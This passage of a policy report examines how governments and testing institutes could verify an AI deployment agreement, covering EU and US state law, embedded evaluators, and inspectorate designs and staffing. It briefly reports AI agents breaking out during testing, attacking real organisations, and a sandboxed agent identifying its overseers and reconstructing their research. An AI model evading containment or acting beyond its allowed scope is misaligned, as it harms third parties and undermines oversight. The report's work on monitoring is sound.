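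The Act doesn't specify how often a provider must repeat its tests. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is more precise. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. According to the passage METR quotes, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They give the AI Office a report on each model when they release it. They must update the report if they have reason to believe their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because of further training, new tools, larger computing budgets or a serious incident.

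A signatory must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, nothing relevant about the model has changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. These rules cover new tools and larger budgets, which the example agreement leaves out. But the developer writes the report and is the first to judge whether a change matters.

The code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless they can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. Evaluators could use this access to repeat a capability test with better tools, but not to find out which version the company was serving to a particular customer.

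The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If a thief had copied the weights, the five-day rule would help with clause 1 of the example agreement, which keeps the model in declared data centres. The rule wouldn't help if the owner had secretly moved a copy, because the owner wouldn't regard this as a breach of its own security.

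The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can ask for access through the provider's API or by other technical means, including access to source code. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

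Since most leading developers are American, this power lets a public authority examine foreign companies' models, as inspectors would have to do under the example agreement. Its strength depends on how much the company wants to sell in Europe. The Act does not apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security. The Commission has no fixed schedule of evaluations.

The Act also has little effect on fine-tuning by customers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 5 × 10²⁶ training run, that threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. The fine-tuning job in the earlier example uses 6 × 10²⁰, about 280,000 times less than the threshold. Clause 4 would restrict that job, but EU law would not require the customer to report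 anything about it as a provider.

### The American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. The law, as quoted by METR, requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, which they must review every year. Companies' frameworks began as voluntary promises, but the state's attorney general can now enforce them under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any developer with these duties.

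The developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. This is the closest any of the state laws comes to clause 5, which requires a new test for a retrained version. But the developer sets the criteria for a substantial modification in its own framework, and no independent body has to test the model.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of evidence that the public does not see in full. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Companies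 may therefore not have to tell California about a theft that they must report to the EU within five days.

According to *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices under California's law because they have most of the expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. California's first choices in applying the law matter a good deal, such as which companies it covers, how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports. The report concludes that the state still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

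SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie report. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois' SB 315 goes further and requires annual independent audits from 2028. These audits could be slow to catch a violation. If each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting it, a violator who started just after an audit would go undetected for two years on average, according to the formula for return visits. The auditors would need access to usage logs and fine-tuning records, because a company's policy documents would not reveal a secret fine-tuning job.

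The federal government has concentrated on the period before release. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Some members of Congress have proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them for independent security audits, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

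Incident reports depend on companies noticing what their models have done, so a 15-day deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not make it discover the incident sooner. Reuters reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' break-outs weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

A legal demand for evidence can end in a dispute. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and sent OpenAI a subpoena. On 16 November he sued the company for creating a public nuisance and for unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling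 state investigations.

The complaint says OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about these incidents. OpenAI replies that it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and will keep sharing information with his office. No court has yet tested the allegations.

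### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House on 29 September 2026. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what they publish.

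Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already made a more specific pledge on 12 September. He promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By the end of November, the two companies had carried out these pledges very differently.

| Evaluator | Company and task | Access | Publication |
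|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic: risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic: the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report | Limited to this task | Needs Anthropic's approval |
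| METR | OpenAI: misbehaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Terms for this assessment not stated in OpenAI's outline of it |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI: whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models and data | Two reports, subject to redactions |
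| Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory | OpenAI: the quality of its tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | One report, with no results on models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models | OpenAI: monitoring and correcting training runs | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

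METR's staff at Anthropic have company computers and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. If customer data includes account records, METR can't check clause 2. Its access could be more useful for checking other clauses, since someone who can see internal systems might notice an unapproved fine-tuning job or a disabled filter.

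OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company linked them to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics said the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, said Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee contacts Apollo's team without OpenAI's approval for such conversations, the team must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

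OpenAI told the broadcaster that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls the pilot a first step and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, and will report publicly what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise calls the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work essential to the agreement.

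For the example agreement, the choice of what to assess is a bigger problem than the limits on access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi argues that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They study whether models misbehave during training and internal use, and whether the company's tests and monitors would detect it. These questions matter, but an inspector would also have to know which users the company served last March and which filters it applied to them.

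Money and staffing affect how independent the evaluators are. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve each member of its team. METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees, but companies have given it access to models and computing for evaluations and other research. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators opposed this kind of commercial tie in an open letter.

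Outside investigators can also be short of time. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Inspectors reading a year of usage logs would face the same problem with far more material.

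### What the evaluators have published

The most substantial result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

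This is good evidence that outsiders with access can correct a company's public account. But readers can't check the correction, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He also said the project had begun well before Amodei's pledge and was separate from it.

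According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report from an earlier pilot review by METR and the non-profit Redwood Research, but the public got only a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months both end in 2027, so their final results could not appear by December 2026.

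### The five clauses

None of these duties would be enough to check any clause of the example agreement completely.

| Clause | Existing duty or pledge that would help | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, declared data centres only | EU duties to protect the weights and report their theft | A list of sites, and a check on secret copies made by the owner |
| 2, vetted users only | SB 53, but only if the developer's own framework promises vetting | Outside access to account records |
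| 3, tested safeguards | EU reports on each model, and the frameworks that SB 53 makes binding | Proof that the tested filters stayed on |
| 4, approved fine-tuning | EU updates when further training undermines the case for safety | Job records, and nearly all fine-tuning by customers |
| 5, new test for a retrained version | SB 53 reports on substantially modified models, EU updates, and the Commission's power to run its own evaluation | A test by an institute before release, and an outside judgement of which changes count |

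Existing laws give the most support to clause 5 because they, like the institutes, focus on models and their risks. They give the least to clauses 1 and 2. The developer provides the first evidence for every clause. The Commission can go beyond that evidence by doing its own evaluation, and the Illinois auditors may also be able to go beyond it from 2028. METR can do so at Anthropic, but only as long as Anthropic lets it stay.

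### Whether governments should require more

A rival state would have good reason to reject evidence that a developer provides voluntarily, because the developer chooses the evaluator, defines the task and can decline to renew the arrangement. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine them.

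Governments also have their own interests. If the United States and China had signed the example agreement, each would be unlikely to accept a reassuring report on the other country's model from evaluators whom the model's developer had approved. A legal duty would make the evidence harder to withhold, but each government would still need a way to check that the other enforced its own law.

The argument against stricter rules is that nobody yet knows which ones work. According to the Carnegie report, acting too early risks entrenching ineffective policies, but waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. AISI's experiments with computing budgets illustrate the first danger, because a law that fixed a small token budget for official tests would have made the best models look much less capable than they are.

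Audits are also expensive, and few organisations can do them. METR, Apollo and Transluce are small groups, and METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor, and have discussed barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would make the shortage of evaluators worse. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the main problem is who pays, because evaluators need a viable business model.

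These objections are strongest against laws that prescribe a particular test and weaker against duties to keep records, because a list of accounts or a record of a fine-tuning job will be as easy to interpret in 2030 as it is now. A law could therefore specify what developers must record, how long they must keep it and who may inspect it, and leave the design of the tests to people who can revise them every few months.

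McCandlish's argument for secrecy would still apply, and it would be stronger if the inspectors worked for a rival country. The law would therefore have to give inspectors access to specific records rather than require companies to publish more.

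## What would the testing institutes have to add?

If a law let inspectors read companies' records, a government would still need people who could interpret them. The testing institutes are the obvious candidates because they already employ specialists in advanced models. But they are set up for short examinations that developers agree to, while checking the example agreement would be permanent work that a developer might resent.

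### What the institutes do now

Some of the institutes' work already takes place after release. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow it to assess models that are already on the market. According to NIST, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the agreements build on earlier voluntary ones. NIST's announcement gives no schedule for the assessments after release and mentions no right to see usage logs or visit data centres.

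AISI had tested over 30 models by late April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to Parliament by Kanishka Narayan, now Britain's AI minister. In July, AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to AISI, they found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. An institute can test an open-weight model, even one from a rival country, without the developer's help.

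The International Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and shifted its focus to measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members have run three joint testing exercises. The second covered testing in different languages and the third covered AI agents, according to Japan AISI's *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました*.

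When the members met in Seoul in July 2026, they compared tools and discussed the difficulties of testing agents. Around that time, the Network also completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Clause 3 of the example agreement would need more than this, because it covers the model together with its filters. According to AISI, the members agreed after their San Diego meeting in December 2025 that evaluators should test whole AI systems, but they had not settled how to do it.

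### A legal right to access and records

An institute that monitors an agreement must be able to return even if the developer objects. Neither the British nor the American institute can currently insist on this. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to access models and halt their deployment.

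AISI's access proved fragile. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The Telegraph made the reversal public on 11 October, and *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarised its report.

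British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access generally. But AISI wrote in September that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Narayan later announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

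Britain could pass a law requiring developers to give AISI access. Narayan said in August that he would consider regulation forcing testing before release if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. But the committee noted that most developers of the best models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Britain could make AISI's access a condition of doing business in Britain, as the EU does with its own powers. A company might then face a British order to hand over a model and an American order not to. The two states in the example agreement would therefore have to place duties on companies and also promise each other not to obstruct inspections.

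The law would also have to name the account lists, fine-tuning records and cloud records that the five clauses require, because a power to test models wouldn't include them.

### Notice of changes and a register of versions

An institute can't decide whether to repeat a test unless it knows that something has changed. Institutes now learn of a new version mainly when a developer offers it for testing or announces it. The Commons committee wants a duty to reassess high-risk systems after material changes in their capabilities, safeguards or use, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The duty would cover most of the changes that can make an old result unreliable.

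The developer would normally be the first to judge what is "material", so it would be safer to require notice of every change to the signed deployment list and let the institute decide which changes need a test. A provider might have to give two weeks' notice of a new checkpoint but be allowed to report an urgent filter repair a day after installing it. Most notices would lead only to an entry in a register.

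The register would hold one entry for each tested version: the hashes of its weights and filters, the tools and token budget used in the test, the scores, and the conditions that would make the result unreliable. It could have prevented much of the confusion over the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The hashes could be public while detailed results on weapons stayed confidential.

This requires no new technology, but the two states would need a common format. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In June 2026 AISI also released its Engineering Playbook, which shares more of its testing software and which it describes as a snapshot of current practice that it will keep updating. If both states used the same software and settings, they could at least tell whether a difference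 in scores came from the model or from the test.

Existing duties to report incidents are a poor substitute for this kind of notice. President Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. But a company that quietly replaced a checkpoint would have no incident to report until something went wrong.

### Secure systems for other people's records

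To check who uses a model, an institute would have to handle a company's account lists and perhaps its customers' conversations. CAISI can work in classified environments, and AISI has experience attacking the internal monitors AI companies use to watch their own models. But a system that protects a few models during a test may not be suitable for millions of records about ordinary users.

AISI's security problems show why a rival state would be nervous. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it placed an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. In the July incident, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. AISI reported on 1 October that it had made its test systems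 more secure but still had work to do.

The institute should therefore keep any customer records off the network where it tests models that can hack. It would be better still to leave the records with the provider and send agreed questions to software there, so that a thief who broke into the institute would find only the answers. Inspectors would need to regularly examine the equipment running that software, because the provider controls the building.

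### Inspectors and permanent staff

AISI publishes tests, research and tools. Counting chips, checking seals on cameras and comparing a job record with a server require different skills, and an institute would have to hire or train people for them. Engineers who have run data centres would probably be more useful here than experts in biology or machine learning.

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which The Indian Express reprinted from the New York Times. Mint's *AI oversight* reported in September that its annual budget is about £66 million. The American center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

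The American center has also lost leaders quickly. It hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. An institute can still run individual tests despite such turnover, but monitoring an agreement for years requires someone who remembers what a company declared two years earlier.

Monitoring would also compete with testing for the same staff. When a developer offers a new model three weeks before launch, an institute will want its best people on that test and may put off the routine job of reading last month's fine-tuning records. A company that wanted to break a limit could time it for that week. Monitoring would therefore need its own staff, whom managers couldn't move to a pre-deployment test when a deadline approached.

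Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. An inspectorate can also lose experienced people by limiting how long they may serve. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) limits its staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already causes a brain drain. Such a limit makes inspectors less likely to become too friendly with the companies they inspect, but with so few specialists available, an AI inspectorate might do better to rotate them between companies.

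### A channel to other states

A finding is of little use to an agreement unless the other state receives it in a form it will believe. The institutes have several arrangements with friendly countries. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and model access. In 2026, AISI agreed with Australia's institute to share research findings, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security.

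China has also set up such an institute, according to The Indian Express, but it is not a member of the International Network. Even if it were, the Network would be an awkward place to report a breach, because its members work on common methods and have not agreed to judge each other's companies.

Each government could also interfere with what its own institute reports. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be altered or toned down to suit the technology industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The critics' worry matters more to a rival state, because China would have no reason to trust a report that found no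 problems with an American model if the White House could have edited it.

The agreement could require inspectors to send each finding to both governments simultaneously, with the evidence and any dissenting opinion attached. It would also need rules on whether companies can be punished for what they disclose. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that an Australian parliamentary committee recommended barring regulators from basing penalties on information that companies must hand over about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties. Protecting these disclosures would encourage companies to report honest mistakes early. In an agreement between rivals, though, the other state would also want assurance that a company couldn't escape punishment for a deliberate breach by reporting it first.

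### How much work would it be?

The estimate below covers one year and uses invented but plausible assumptions. It applies to models in one of the two countries.

- Each model gets 12 small updates or new filters a year, each of which needs a short test by three people for two weeks.
- Each model needs two full tests a year, because of retraining or because six months have passed. A full test takes ten people six weeks.
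- Inspectors visit each declared data centre 2.4 times a year on average. A visit takes four people a week, including travel and the report.
- Ten people per provider work all year on notices, the register, log queries and alarms.
- One named model runs in 10 data centres. Ten models from five providers share 40.

| Work in a year, in person-weeks | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Short tests | 72 | 720 |
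| Full tests | 120 | 1,200 |
| Visits to data centres | 96 | 384 |
| Records and alarms | 440 | 2,200 |
| Total | 728 | 4,504 |

If each person works 44 weeks a year, the example agreement needs about 17 people for its one model. Adding 50% for management, legal advice, security and training brings this to 25. An institute the size of AISI could manage that with some reorganisation. Ten models would need about 150 people, 1.5 times AISI's staff in May.

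At AISI's ratio of budget to staff, 150 people would cost about £100 million (around $135 million) a year, more than 13 times what the American center receives. This estimate is rough because AISI's budget also pays for outside research, and it leaves out the cost of trusted computing clusters and sensors.

The number of staff needed depends heavily on how often models are updated. If each model changed every week instead of every month, short tests alone would take 3,120 person-weeks and the total staff would rise to about 235. Automated tests might reduce this a lot, but someone would still have to check the results. With monthly updates, the total staff would fall to about 116 if better software halved the work on records and alarms.

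Visits account for less than a tenth of the work for ten models. The 96 visits are about 3 per cent of the IAEA's roughly 3,000 verification activities a year, although the rate per site is almost the same. An AI inspectorate for declared sites could therefore be far smaller than the nuclear one, but it would need a larger share of highly paid specialists. Looking for undeclared sites and tracking individual chips would add work, possibly a great deal if the states wanted to find a hidden group of only a thousand chips.

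### Giving the job to the existing institutes

The simplest design would add monitoring to the institutes' present duties. They know the models, have working relationships with the developers and could start sooner than a new body. Combining the two jobs would also help with difficult cases, because someone who had watched a model attack a simulated network would be more likely to recognise the same pattern in a usage log. At 25 people for one model, the cost would be modest, at least in Britain.

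The main objection is that monitoring could damage the cooperation that good tests depend on. AISI's testers tell developers how they got past a model's safeguards, and the developers try to fix the weakness and report back. Xander Davies, who leads one of AISI's teams, told the New York Times that developers "actually strengthen their system with us". Developers might be less open if the same institute could report them to a foreign government for breaking an agreement. A legal right of access would force them to hand over what the law listed, but it couldn't make their engineers volunteer information that testers didn't know to ask for.

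AISI currently leans towards cooperation. On 12 October 2026 it set out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need, and said it would work with industry and others to develop them. It would need new powers, and probably a different attitude, to enforce these practices.

### A separate inspectorate

The Commons committee recommends a new statutory regulator, separate from AISI, with powers to demand independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training and suspend services. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. The Australian government announced a similar plan on 10 November for a new AI safety regulator to enforce mandatory standards, including independent evaluation, but neither proposal is law yet.

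This would protect the institutes' working relationships and let the inspectorate hire accountants, data-centre engineers and lawyers. The inspectorate could order a test whenever it suspected from its records that a model had changed, and the institute would still control the method. It would also be clear who was responsible if nobody visited a site for a year.

One drawback of having two bodies is that they would compete for the same few experts. Information could also be lost or delayed between them, as it would be if the inspectorate noticed an unfamiliar checkpoint in March and the institute heard of it in May. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single statutory body to oversee AI companies and monitor risks, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee was concerned that responsibility in Britain is already scattered among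 many regulators, and adding another might make that worse.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also argue for a purpose-built inspectorate, but want it to be international. They would model its organisation on the OPCW, particularly in how it deals with industry, and oppose giving the IAEA extra duties for AI. They argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. That would help where rivals have to accept each other's evidence, but the United States and China would first have to let foreign officials into some of their most sensitive buildings.

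### National monitors with an international check

Under the third design, each country would monitor its own companies and an international body would check the national monitors. Customer records and model weights could stay in the company's home country, and foreign inspectors would see only samples. A multinational company wouldn't have to undergo the same inspection in ten countries. The Australian committee similarly proposed that developers training models abroad could meet Australia's requirements through the network of institutes.

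A national body may protect its own country's interests. NIST (2026) said in February that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the International Network. This is normal for a government agency, but it makes CAISI poorly suited to judge an American company on China's behalf. The international body would therefore have to repeat some of the national bodies' work rather than only read their reports.

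An international body would have to repeat many of a national body's visits to have a good chance of detecting a cover-up. Suppose the national body makes 96 visits in a year and covers up what it found on five of them. If the international body repeats 10 visits at random, it has about a 43 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. Repeating 40 visits raises the chance to 94 per cent, but that is about two-fifths of the national body's work. These figures assume that the evidence is still there when the second team arrives.

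For the example agreement, a separate inspectorate in each country looks like the best starting point, with inspectors from the other state joining a random share of visits. The visiting inspectors would see the evidence at the same time as the national team, so it couldn't disappear before a second visit. The institutes would supply the tests. This arrangement keeps most of the secrecy of national monitoring, but each government would have to accept foreign inspectors at short notice.

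Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could act as an honest broker in technical matters because it belongs to neither AI superpower. That claim is weakened because AISI needs American permission to see American models, and Beijing may not regard a close American ally as neutral. AISI might still be acceptable to both sides if it maintained a shared testing method that they could inspect.

Britain is moving in that direction. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that he was opening AISI's expertise to other countries, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham hopes for a G20 pact, the "Manchester Compact", that would include checks on developers by independent experts. The Commons committee has asked ministers to publish their objectives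 for the G20 presidency by mid-February, including an assessment of treaty options. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) cited President Trump's position that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.
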